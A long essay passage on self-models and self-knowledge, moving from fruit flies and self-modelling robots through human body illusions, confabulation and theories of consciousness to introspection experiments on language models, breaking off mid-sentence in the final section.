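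Strauss, Poeck and colleagues (2019), in *Drosophila Acquires a Long-Lasting Body-Size Memory from Visual Feedback*, found that flies raised in the dark overestimate their size and attempt gaps that are much too wide. Flies correct this by walking around in the light, using the way nearby objects shift across the eye as they move. The experimenters also made flies underestimate their size by artificially reducing this shift while the flies were learning. These flies later made fewer attempts to climb, as Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Fruit flies learn their body size once for an entire lifetime* (2019) reports.

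The memory seems to last for life. Flies that spent three days in the light and then 21 days in the dark attempted as many gaps as three-day-old flies. Flies therefore use early evidence to form the estimate and then apparently stop correcting it, which does little harm in an animal whose size is fixed. According to *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion*, some mutant flies with a learning defect never adjust and keep trying to cross gaps that are clearly impossible.

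This is nearly an intervention on a self-model, since the experimenters changed what the flies had learned and their choices changed to match. But it isn't certain that the memory is about the fly. A fly that saw too little image motion might have learned that its steps are short, or that objects are farther away than they seem, and either would put it off climbing. (The same kind of ambiguity arises with the signal that tells *E. coli* whether conditions are improving.)

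The memory could also be very simple. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* describes a simulated six-legged robot with a network of artificial neurons based on the fly's brain. The network predicts whether the robot can reach an object within twelve steps. The robot then tries, and each wrong prediction shifts a single threshold. The threshold comes to suit the robot's body, but the robot can't use it to judge whether it would fit under a table.

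### The robot that finds out its own shape

It is much easier to say what a robot's self-model contains, because engineers can read it. In 2006 Bongard, Zykov and Lipson gave their four-legged robot a program that allowed for any flat arrangement of eight limb segments, in chains or branching trees. The robot had to find out which arrangement was its own:

1. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
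2. It generated 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body, and adjusted them until they came close to reproducing the tilt.
3. It searched for a movement about which the candidates disagreed most, because the result would rule out the most candidates.
4. It made that movement, added the result to its data and improved the models again.
5. After 16 movements, it took the most accurate model and searched for a way of walking that would carry the simulated body forward.
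6. It then walked that way itself.

The lower part of one leg then came off. The robot repeated the process starting from its existing model, this time keeping the layout fixed and adjusting only the sizes of the parts. It found that one leg was shorter and planned a new gait that let it keep moving forward.

The engineers compared this procedure with two others that used random movements. In one, the robot made all 16 movements before it built any models. In the other, it alternated between moving and modelling. All three procedures used about the same amount of computation, and the engineers ran each one 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

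| | Movements chosen by disagreement | Random, all at once | Random, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct layout | 13 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 7.3 cm | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 2.2 cm | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm |

With only 30 runs per procedure, the differences in the first row could easily be due to chance, but those in the other two rows are more convincing. Even the best procedure found the correct layout in less than half of its runs, so the engineers planned the gaits with the model from the most successful run. They identified that run by how closely its candidate models agreed, which the robot could have computed itself.

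These comparisons show that choosing informative movements helps, but the robot built a self-model in all three conditions, so they can't show whether having one helps. The walking tests provide evidence that it does. The engineers used the model to plan 30 gaits, and the real robot tended to move forward when it ran them. It showed no such trend with 30 random patterns of movement. The real distances differed somewhat from the predicted ones, probably in part because friction is hard to simulate.

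Random movement is a weak baseline, though. Robots can also learn to walk or recover from damage without a self-model, by physically trying movements and keeping what works. A self-model lets the robot run most of its trials in simulation instead. To build its model, the robot simulated bodies about 250,000 times but made only 16 physical movements. Learning by physical trial and error takes hundreds or thousands of tests.

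The experiment also prompted talk of machine consciousness. In Defense One's *Building An Unkillable Robot* (2015), Bongard said it was an open question whether people and animals are conscious "in a similar way" and rehearse actions with a self-image. The experiment showed that the robot rehearses actions with a self-image, but it did not show whether the robot has experience.

### Robots that learn their shape from cameras

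The four-legged robot's program already contained simulated limbs, so the robot had only to arrange and resize them. Later robots start with less. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, had a robot arm move at random while five depth cameras recorded its shape. A neural network then learned a function

f(point in space, joint angles)

that gives the distance from the point to the surface of the arm, and is zero on the surface itself. The robot can therefore work out which parts of the room its body would occupy in a position that it has never taken up. The model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the size of the workspace.

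Suppose the arm has to touch a ball. The robot picks thousands of sets of joint angles and uses the model to calculate how far the arm's surface would be from the ball for each set. It adjusts the angles to shrink that distance and keeps the best result. If an obstacle is in the way, the robot uses the model to check many possible positions along the route and rejects any in which part of the arm would hit the obstacle. The answer to the fifth question is clearly yes, because the model covers what would happen to the robot's own body under each option.

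*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025) replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Its robots, two arms with four joints each, learned from images of 100 by 100 pixels. The network predicts which points in space the arm fills, calculates the outline that shape would present to the camera, and compares it with the real outline. The model takes up 333 kilobytes. One of the arms used models of this kind to trace a spiral in the air and to steer around obstacles whose positions the engineers supplied.

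Hu and colleagues then fitted a bent part to simulate damage. The images no longer matched the model's predictions, which showed that something was wrong, and further training on new images corrected the model. They repeated the retraining with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images to see how much data the correction needed.

Hu and colleagues compare the method to a person learning from a mirror. The comparison is a little generous, because software picks out the robot's arm in the picture by its colour, while a child has to discover which part of the reflection is their own body. The accuracy tests are also limited. The researchers had no independent way to measure the arm's three-dimensional shape, so they compared predicted outlines with real ones. The model did better than a randomly chosen training image and the image with the most similar joint angles, but neither is a demanding baseline.

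A robot can also plan with a body model it hasn't learned. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* describes such a model for HECTOR, a six-legged walking robot. The designers wrote the model's equations in advance. The model coordinates the robot's legs as it walks. In simulations, when the robot got into difficulty, the designers disconnected the model from the motors and used it to test other movements internally. The robot carried out a movement only if the test succeeded. The model works well for a body that doesn't change, but experience doesn't correct it if the robot loses a leg.

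### Changing the model and leaving the body alone

Hu and colleagues changed the arm's body, and the robot's self-model was later updated to match. To test whether a robot uses its self-model, we could change the model and leave the body alone. For example, we could load the model that the robot learned with the bent part while its arm is straight. If the robot uses the model, it should reach for a ball as if its arm were bent, and miss by a distance and direction we can predict. Similarly, if the four-legged robot uses its model, it should limp on undamaged legs when we give it the model of its damaged body. As with the mark on the ship's map, the mistake has to fit the change in the model, because cutting a wire would also change what the robot did.

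We can be fairly sure of the outcome without running the experiment, because these robots' programs calculate movements from the model. Running it could still show which parts of the model matter. If the same gait suited both the damaged body and the whole one, an error about that leg would not change how the robot walked.

Nobody can load a different body model into a bumblebee. Biologists don't know whether a bee stores its size as a single quantity, or where. Trimming its wings or attaching something to them would change its body, how it flies and what it feels in flight. If the bee then turned at different gaps, it might be responding to any of these changes. Silencing neurons could make the bee misjudge gaps, but that might be because it impaired the bee's vision or steering.

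Raising bees with altered visual feedback, as the Mainz researchers did with flies, looks more promising. The experimenters would still have to show that the bees misjudged their own size rather than the distance to the gap. They could test the same bees in the dark, at holes the bees had to judge by touch. If bees that had learned to act as if they were smaller also tried to squeeze into holes that were too tight, their mistake would be hard to explain by distance alone. People are much easier to test, because some illusions can change where they feel their bodies are in just a few minutes.

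## The human sense of self

A robot arm can have an accurate model of its own shape, but few people think it feels like anything to be the arm. Humans have self-models too, and they also experience being someone. Some theories explain that experience by a special feature of the human self-model, or by what that model represents. According to others, the experience depends on something else.

### A model we can't recognize as a model

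When you look at a photograph of a beach, you can tell it's a photograph. When you look at a real beach, your brain produces a representation of it, but you notice only the beach. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, calls this transparency. A representation is transparent when the system using it can't attend to the processing that produced it, and so experiences only the thing represented.

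Metzinger thinks the same is true of the brain's model of the whole person, which includes her posture, mood and thoughts. She can't recognize it as a model, so she experiences its content as herself. This is why he denies that selves exist. On his view, an organism constantly confuses itself with the content of a model in its brain.

Transparency can't be the whole explanation, because a laptop can't recognize its battery estimate as an estimate either. Metzinger uses a transparent self-model to explain why, in a system that is already conscious, experience seems to belong to someone. He thinks the simplest kind of consciousness requires a transparent model of the world whose contents appear to be happening now and are available to many abilities at once, such as attention and the control of action. A system that met only these conditions would experience the presence of a world, without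 any point of view on it. Adding a transparent self-model gives the system a sense of self and lets it represent its relation to other things, as in "I am someone who is reaching for this cup".

People who accept this theory still feel like selves, much as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them. The theory predicts this, but so does the view that selves are real. The disagreement is also partly about what "self" means. Metzinger denies that anyone has an unchanging core that could exist on its own. Ismael could agree with him and still call an organism a self if it uses a model of itself to guide its behavior.

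### A model of attention

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Graziano (2024) starts from the fact that people say they have experiences, and argues that people can report only what their brains have encoded. You can't describe the complicated pattern of blood flow in your brain, for example, because your brain doesn't turn it into information you can think or talk about. So if you say you have a subjective experience of an apple, your brain must contain information that depicts you as having that experience.

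Graziano thinks this information is a simplified model of attention, which he calls an attention schema. Attention is the process by which some signals in the brain outcompete others and have more effect on the rest of the brain. The brain uses the schema to control attention, just as it uses a model of the arm to control the arm. The schema leaves out nerve cells and how they compete, because the brain doesn't need those details to control attention. It instead depicts attention as an invisible essence that takes hold of things. When people consult the schema, they conclude that they have such an essence inside them. Graziano prefers to call this a caricature rather than an illusion, because attention is a real process.

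His main evidence is that attention and reported experience nearly always occur together. Drivers who say they weren't conscious of a road sign almost certainly paid it no attention. In some laboratory experiments, however, one occurs without the other. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, explain this by saying that a model sometimes fails to match what it represents. That is plausible, since people can feel an arm they no longer have, but it means neither a match nor a mismatch between attention and reported experience counts against the theory.

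The claim that the model helps to control attention is easier to test. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small neural network to play catch. A ball fell through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, and the network had to move a paddle underneath it. Random noise hid the ball except within a "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels that the network could move. At each step, the network gained half a point if the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point if it didn't. At the end, it gained two points if it caught the ball and lost two if it missed. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was.

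With the second grid, the network learned to follow the ball and catch it. When Wilterson and Graziano disabled the grid after training, the network did much worse, but any network might do worse after losing an input it had learned to rely on. There is stronger evidence that the grid helped: a network trained without it from the start learned poorly, although in theory it had enough information to learn the task. Wilterson and Graziano built this attention schema into the network, but *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) reports that an agent with extra resources learned by itself to use them to track its own attention. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), agents with an attention schema were also better at judging what other agents were attending to.

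A stricter test would be to make the second grid wrong, like moving the mark on the ship's map. If the grid showed the spotlight one pixel to the left of its true position, the network should steer the spotlight one pixel too far to the right.

These experiments support the claim about control but not the claim about experience. Graziano thinks that once we have explained why people believe and say that they have experiences, there is nothing left to explain. If experience were something extra, he argues, it would have to act on nerve cells before anyone could talk about it, and nobody has found a mechanism for that. Critics of this kind of theory reply that a toothache hurts however badly the brain describes it, and that the hurting still needs explaining. Graziano's argument shows that what people say about experience depends on a model that may be inaccurate, but it doesn't rule out the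 existence of experience. He admits that his argument about reports would hold even if experience did exist as something extra.

### The rubber hand

A simple experiment can mislead people about their own bodies within a few minutes. In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each volunteer's left hand behind a screen and put a rubber left hand in view. They stroked both hands with paintbrushes at the same time while the volunteer watched the rubber one. On a questionnaire, people reported that they seemed to feel the brush they could see, and often that the rubber hand felt like their own.

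In a second experiment, volunteers closed their eyes and ran their right forefinger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with their left forefinger. After the illusion they stopped too close to the rubber hand, and those who reported the illusion for longer made larger errors. The illusion was much weaker when the two hands were stroked out of time.

Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, explains this as a change in how much the brain trusts each of its senses. A standard model of how the brain combines two signals weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

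felt position = (p_v x_v + p_b x_b) / (p_v + p_b)

Here x_v is the hand's position as estimated from vision, x_b is its position as estimated from the body's sense of position, and p_v and p_b are the precisions of those estimates. Suppose the real hand is at 0 and the rubber hand is 15 centimetres away. If the brain treats the body's signal as four times as precise as vision, the hand feels as if it is at 15/5 = 3 centimetres. If the matching strokes lead the brain to halve the weight it gives the body's signal, the hand feels as if it is at 15/3 = 5 centimetres.

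Researchers have since disputed how much of the illusion comes from suggestion. In 2020 Peter Lush, Anil Seth, Zoltan Dienes and others tested more than 300 people and found that those who responded more strongly to hypnotic suggestions also reported stronger illusions. Lush showed separately that people who had only read about the procedure and watched a video of it could guess the usual results, including that matching strokes produce a stronger illusion than mismatched ones. So the mismatched strokes, which experimenters had used as a control for more than twenty years, didn't rule out the effects of expectation.

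Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues reanalysed the 2020 data and replied that suggestible people gave higher ratings whether or not the strokes matched. The difference between the ratings for matched and unmatched strokes, which they regard as the real measure of the illusion, had no clear relation to suggestibility. Lush and Seth answered that people's expectations also differ between the two conditions, so subtracting one rating from the other doesn't remove the effect of expectation. The questionnaire results are therefore weaker evidence about how the brain combines the senses than they once seemed. But Lush and his colleagues think that suggestion can change what people really feel, rather than just making them say what the experimenter wants to hear. If so, the self-model is still wrong about the hand, but because of suggestion rather than the way the brain combines the senses.

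The rubber hand illusion is close to an intervention on the brain's model of the body, since it changes where people feel their hand is without moving it. Marjolein Kammers and colleagues found in 2009 that people under the illusion misjudged where their hand was but still made fast pointing movements accurately. In a later experiment, an illusion about the posture of the finger and thumb did affect how people grasped an object. It seems that the brain uses several sources of information about the arm, and the position people report isn't always the one that guides a movement.

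### Patients who deny their paralysis

After a stroke, usually in the right half of the brain, some people can't move their left arm but insist that they can. Neurologists call this anosognosia. When asked to clap, a patient may raise her right hand, stop it in mid-air and say she has clapped. Her model of her own abilities is wrong, and seeing the arm lie still doesn't correct it, at least for a time.

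One explanation is that the stroke has damaged the brain's ability to check its predictions about movement. When you decide to raise your arm, your brain predicts how the movement will feel and compares this with signals from the senses. If the comparison is faulty, the patient may experience the movement her brain predicted. In 2008 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this by placing a rubber hand where each patient's paralysed hand would be. Patients who denied their paralysis were more likely than other paralysed patients to say that the motionless rubber hand had moved, but mainly when they had just tried to raise their own hand. The study had only eight patients, but the result fits the idea that intending to move produces the false belief.

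The false model can also affect what patients do. V. S. Ramachandran offered a few of them a choice between a one-handed task with a small prize and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, with a larger prize. They usually chose the two-handed task, and they didn't learn from failing at it. They based their choice on a model of their own abilities, and the error in that model explains why they chose badly.

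A false belief that one hand is moving can change how the other hand moves. When healthy people draw circles with one hand and straight lines with the other, the lines bulge into ovals, because each hand's movement interferes with the other's. In 2012 Francesca Garbarini and colleagues asked patients whose left hand was paralysed to draw lines with the right hand while trying to draw circles with the left. The lines bulged only for patients who believed their left hand was moving.

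A stroke damages many things at once, so this isn't a clean test of the self-model. Patients' actions also don't always match what they say. Some who deny their paralysis still pick up a tray by the middle with one hand, as someone who knew about the paralysis would. Like the people who pointed accurately during the rubber hand illusion, they seem to have information about their bodies that doesn't affect what they say.

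### Wrong about our own reasons

People also have beliefs about why they do things. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in front of them, was the best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

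Nisbett and Wilson argue that we often explain our choices by applying common theories about why people do things, rather than by observing what happened in our minds. In one study, people who judged a job applicant were no better at saying what had influenced them than outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation. For most of the judgements, both groups gave similar wrong answers.

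Critics have replied that the shoppers may not have been so wrong about their reasons. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the last pair, position affected their choice only through how the stockings seemed to them. A shopper who said she liked the knit would be correctly reporting the last step that led to her choice but missing the earlier ones. She would still be wrong if she thought she would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay on the table, because the stockings were identical.

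The shopper gave her explanation after she had chosen, so this self-model seems to have played no part in the choice. It resembles the map on Ismael's ship when nobody passes the navigators' decisions to the helm. Such explanations can still affect later choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained why they had "chosen" that face. In a later version of the experiment, people chose between the same faces again, and their false belief about their own preference made them more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected.

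### Experience without a self-model

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to a system's causal structure. Safron (2020), in *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness*, explains that the theory starts from the assumption that every experience has certain features. For example, when you see a red apple, you experience its colour and shape as one whole. According to the theory, a conscious system must therefore also be a whole, meaning that its parts affect one another in ways that would be lost if the system were cut up. A number called phi measures how much would be lost.

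If two lights each copy the other's state once a second, you can predict the next state of both from their present states. If you cut the wires between them and study each light alone, you can't predict anything. If each light instead copies its own state, you can separate them and still predict both, so phi is zero. On this theory, the first pair could have a very faint experience, although nothing in the pair represents the pair as a whole. Even a single elementary particle might be conscious, Safron notes, while a program on an ordinary computer would not be, however good its model of itself.

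The theory doesn't necessarily make a hurricane conscious, because it counts a system as conscious only if its phi is higher than that of the larger and smaller systems that overlap with it. If a small patch of air had a higher phi than the whole storm, the patch would qualify instead of the storm. Nobody can calculate this for a real storm, since even a system of 300 parts can be divided in two in about 10⁹⁰ ways.

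Graziano objects that integrated information theory implies that almost everything is conscious, and that it doesn't explain how phi could lead people to say they are conscious. Supporters can answer the second objection by saying that experience is a causal structure, so it doesn't need a separate way to act on the brain. But the theory still doesn't explain how people's reports track that structure. Safron proposes a compromise in which integrated information gives rise to experience only in a system that models both itself and its world.

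Anil Seth, one of the researchers in the dispute about the rubber hand, argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Reichert sets out and criticizes his argument in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* Seth holds that what we consciously perceive is the brain's best prediction of what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also predicts and regulates the state of the body to keep it alive. Some evidence suggests that this affects how we see the world. Deane cites an experiment in which people given false feedback that their hearts were racing were more likely to see neutral images as fearful. Seth traces the regulation of the body down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, and he uses the free energy principle to treat perception and self-maintenance as one process.

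Reichert, who used to work in computational neuroscience, replies that Seth shows only that experience might depend on life, not that it probably does. Brains differ from computers in many ways, and Seth doesn't explain why it should matter for experience that cells regenerate. He also doesn't explain what separates conscious living things from those that aren't conscious. The free energy principle can't explain the difference, since it applies to bacteria as much as to people.

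Reports of drug experiences more directly challenge theories that all experience involves a self. People who have taken the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT sometimes describe vivid experiences in which their sense of self disappeared completely. Deane quotes one who wrote, "There was no me. There was no ego." Philosophers such as Raphaël Millière take these reports as evidence that experience can occur without any self-consciousness, which Metzinger's theory allows.

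Deane's own theory ties experience to a self-model, so he needs another answer. He thinks experience depends on "subjective valuation", the brain's estimate of how well its actions will bring about the states it needs. On his account, psychedelics loosen the brain's high-level expectations, so many more unexpected signals get through. The results of the brain's actions become so unpredictable that it stops representing itself as in control, and the person feels that her self has dissolved. But the valuation continues, which is why people also report bliss or terror.

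This explains why strong feelings remain when the self seems to disappear. But Deane adds that his theory doesn't claim experience requires self-consciousness if the term is strictly defined as representing oneself as oneself. Reports of the self disappearing therefore can't refute his theory on either definition. To test it, researchers would need to measure subjective valuation separately and look for experiences that occur without it.

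### Which other systems qualify?

If having a self-model were enough for experience, a laptop that estimates its battery level would have experience. Requiring the rich self-model of an adult human might exclude babies and most animals. Prediction is too common to determine which systems are conscious. Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Michael Herzog argue that a theory of consciousness should identify which systems are conscious besides people who are awake, and that theories based on prediction don't.

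Deane answers that we should look at how an animal handles the sensations its own movements cause. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons, suppresses reflexes that its own movements would otherwise trigger, much as a cricket suppresses the sound of its own song. There is no evidence that the worm has a structured model of itself or compares possible actions. When hungry, it moves around more, but at random, whereas hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Deane thinks the worm is unlikely to be conscious.

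He sees better evidence in animals that use predictions about their own actions to learn and plan. A bat compares each call with its echo to work out where things are and how fast they are moving. A young songbird compares its own song with the one it is trying to copy. Primates keep a record of the eye movement they are making to plan the next one.

This partly answers the objection by giving biologists something to look for. But these abilities are evidence of experience only if Deane's theory is right, and engineers could build most of them into a robot. Suppose the robot that worked out its own shape relied on its plans only when its candidate self-models agreed, and chose whichever task was most likely to keep its battery charged. It would then have a simple estimate of how well it could get what it needed. Deane would have to accept that this robot might have experiences, or say what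 it still lacks. The robot would meet Friston's requirement that a system consider the consequences of its own actions.

### What can suffer

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Many philosophers think that anything that can suffer has moral status, but they disagree about what suffering requires.

In a 2017 essay, Metzinger argues that suffering requires a conscious self-model. On his account, a bad state must be part of that model, and the model must be transparent, so that the being experiences the state as its own and can't distance itself from it. Some patients on morphine say they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them, which suggests that a painful sensation isn't always enough for suffering. Metzinger can explain this by saying that the patients no longer identify with the pain.

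Alternatively, feeling bad may be enough for suffering. Deane holds that feeling good or bad is the most basic part of experience. He discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that it might occur as a "wash" of feeling that isn't clearly about the organism or its surroundings. On this view, the morphine patients are free of suffering because the sensation no longer feels bad, whether or not they represent it as theirs.

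The two views differ on whether someone who has lost all sense of self but is still in agony is suffering. If suffering requires a self-model, she isn't, which is hard to believe. Metzinger could reply that agony this intense must involve some self-model, even if she can't describe it afterwards. That may be true of terror, which seems to involve a threat to someone, but it is less obvious for nausea or pain.

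Neither view gives us any reason to worry about the hurricane. It has no self-model, and nothing in it seems to register that things are going well or badly. Integrated information theory doesn't entirely rule out experience in moving air, but any such experience might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and we wouldn't know how to improve it.

The choice between the views matters more for simple animals. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders at a normal temperature and feeders heated to 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when both kinds held equally sweet sugar water, but used them more when theirs was sweeter. So the bees were weighing the heat against the food, not just pulling away by reflex. If feeling is enough for suffering, this is significant evidence that bees can suffer, though a machine could make the same trade-off without feeling anything.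 If suffering requires a conscious self-model, the experiment is much weaker evidence, because a bee could weigh heat against sugar without representing itself at all. On Metzinger's view, the nematode probably can't suffer, because it has no self-model. If feeling is enough, it might, but only if Deane is wrong to doubt that it feels anything.

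## Language models that report on themselves

Unlike a bumblebee, a language model can describe itself in words when asked. Language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, are large neural networks that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They write by making these predictions one at a time. After this initial training, developers train them further to answer as a helpful assistant.

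A language model's fluent talk about itself is weak evidence that it has a self-model. Human writing is full of diaries, confessions and interviews, so a network that has learned to continue such text can write "I feel uneasy about this" without using any information about its own state. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" for this reason. Denials aren't reliable either, because developers may have trained the model to deny having thoughts.

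Experimenters therefore look for answers that a model couldn't have copied from its training text. They might find four different things:

- Facts about the model. It may correctly state that it is a neural network because its training taught it to, much as a person might know her blood group from a card.
- Knowledge of its own dispositions, such as whether it tends to take risks.
- Access to its current internal state, such as which concept is active in the network now.
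- Use of any of this information in choosing what to do.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained language models on examples of a behaviour that did not include a description of it. One model was trained on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. When the researchers asked how it tended to choose between lotteries, it answered that it was risk-seeking.

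Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change. One model learned to take risks, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get its partner to say a secret word that it could not say itself. The training adjusted only one layer of each network. The models correctly described what they had learned in 100 per cent of answers about risk, 85 per cent about code, and 66 or 56 per cent about the game, depending on the secret word.

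Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the training with a single fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, which they added to the network's internal state. The model described itself correctly about as often as before. This suggests that the vector may make everything to do with risk more likely, so that the model picks the risky lottery and also answers "risk" when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety. The choice and the description would then have a common cause, and neither would depend on the other.

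The models also did not seem to have a general ability to describe themselves. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and adding the vector from one experiment in the other produced the right description in only 10 to 22 per cent of answers.

The common-cause explanation works less well for an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights, which set how much each feature of an option counted. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. A general push towards one idea wouldn't explain accurate reports of several different weights. The models may have recalled stored facts about how they tend to choose instead of observing their own decision-making, but those facts would still be a small self-model.

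In an earlier experiment, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Siyuan Song and colleagues later found that models generally predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Every model is most similar to itself, and in their tests of grammatical judgements this similarity largely explained any advantage a model had in predicting itself.

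*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by stored facts. Models were trained to explain their behaviour on a fixed set of explanations, all describing the original model. Training also changed how the models behaved, and in all five models tested, the explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old. Perhaps a model partly works out what it would do and then describes the result, as you might find out whether you can reach a shelf by starting to reach.

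### Planting a concept in the network

To test whether a model has access to its current state, an experimenter can change that state and ask about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Claude, in experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025:

1. He asked the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Subtracting the average for other words left a vector v for that concept.
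2. He told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials he added the vector while the model read the question and answered, changing a layer's activations h to h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. He counted a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

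Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is very probably below 3 per cent. When Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model didn't start answering yes.

Most trials still failed. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The model also did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 answers then suggested that it had detected the concept. Even successful answers contained details that nobody could check, such as how the thought "felt".

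In another experiment, Lindsey changed a model's record of what it had been about to say. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced reply, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect. People have also accepted and explained choices they didn't make, when experimenters swapped the photographs they had chosen for others.

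This is close to an intervention on a self-model, because the injected record misled the model about its own earlier state. But there may be a simpler explanation. A network that predicts text benefits from checking whether each word fits its earlier prediction, and Lindsey suggests that the model could be using only this check to decide whether a word was intended.

### Detecting something without knowing what

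Other researchers have since found similar effects in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection up to 54 per cent of the time and Llama up to 32 per cent, depending on the layer. Qwen named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time and Llama at most 13 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

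Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. A model that could partly identify the concept should have made guesses related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices.

An injection might also just make a model more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in small open models. In all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injection made "yes" more likely by nearly the same amount for the question about an injected thought as for a factual question whose answer was no. Larger models have this problem too. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald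 Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made either claim.

A bias towards answering yes can't explain all the evidence that models detect injections. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), models with this bias could still identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, at least when the injection was in an early layer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed signs of detecting an injection that the experimenters had removed before they asked about it. But these abilities depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Adding a document about introspection improved the Qwen model's accuracy but lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

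*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces part of the mechanism in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Some parts of the network push it towards answering "No" by default. Other parts, in earlier layers, respond to an injection by suppressing those that produce the "No". Before its developers trained it as an assistant, the model reported injections about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers gave no indication of whether an injection had occurred. The ability to detect injections appeared after training that compares better and worse replies.

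Removing the network's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent. This suggests that the usual detection rate of 10 or 20 per cent may be low partly because these models tend not to report thoughts they detect, and not only because they fail to detect them.

The hardest objection comes from Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "someone changed my activations" and "something here is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when the instructions explained the difference. (They couldn't test the versions of Claude that Lindsey used, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter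 the activations of those models.)

A signal that something is odd might be about the network's own processing or about the text it is reading. *E. coli* raised the same difficulty, because its chemistry responds in the same way to richer surroundings and to its own progress. The signal's function might settle which one it is about, but nobody trained these models to detect injections, so the mechanism presumably developed for some other purpose. If that purpose was to spot strange text, then a model that answers "yes" after an injection is mistaken about the text, even though its answer looks like insight.

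Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier using only the input words did as well as the models. When the labels were no longer related to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

### States that a model can put into words

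Some of a network's states affect what it reports much more than others do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to identify them in Claude. For the activations h at a given layer, they calculate

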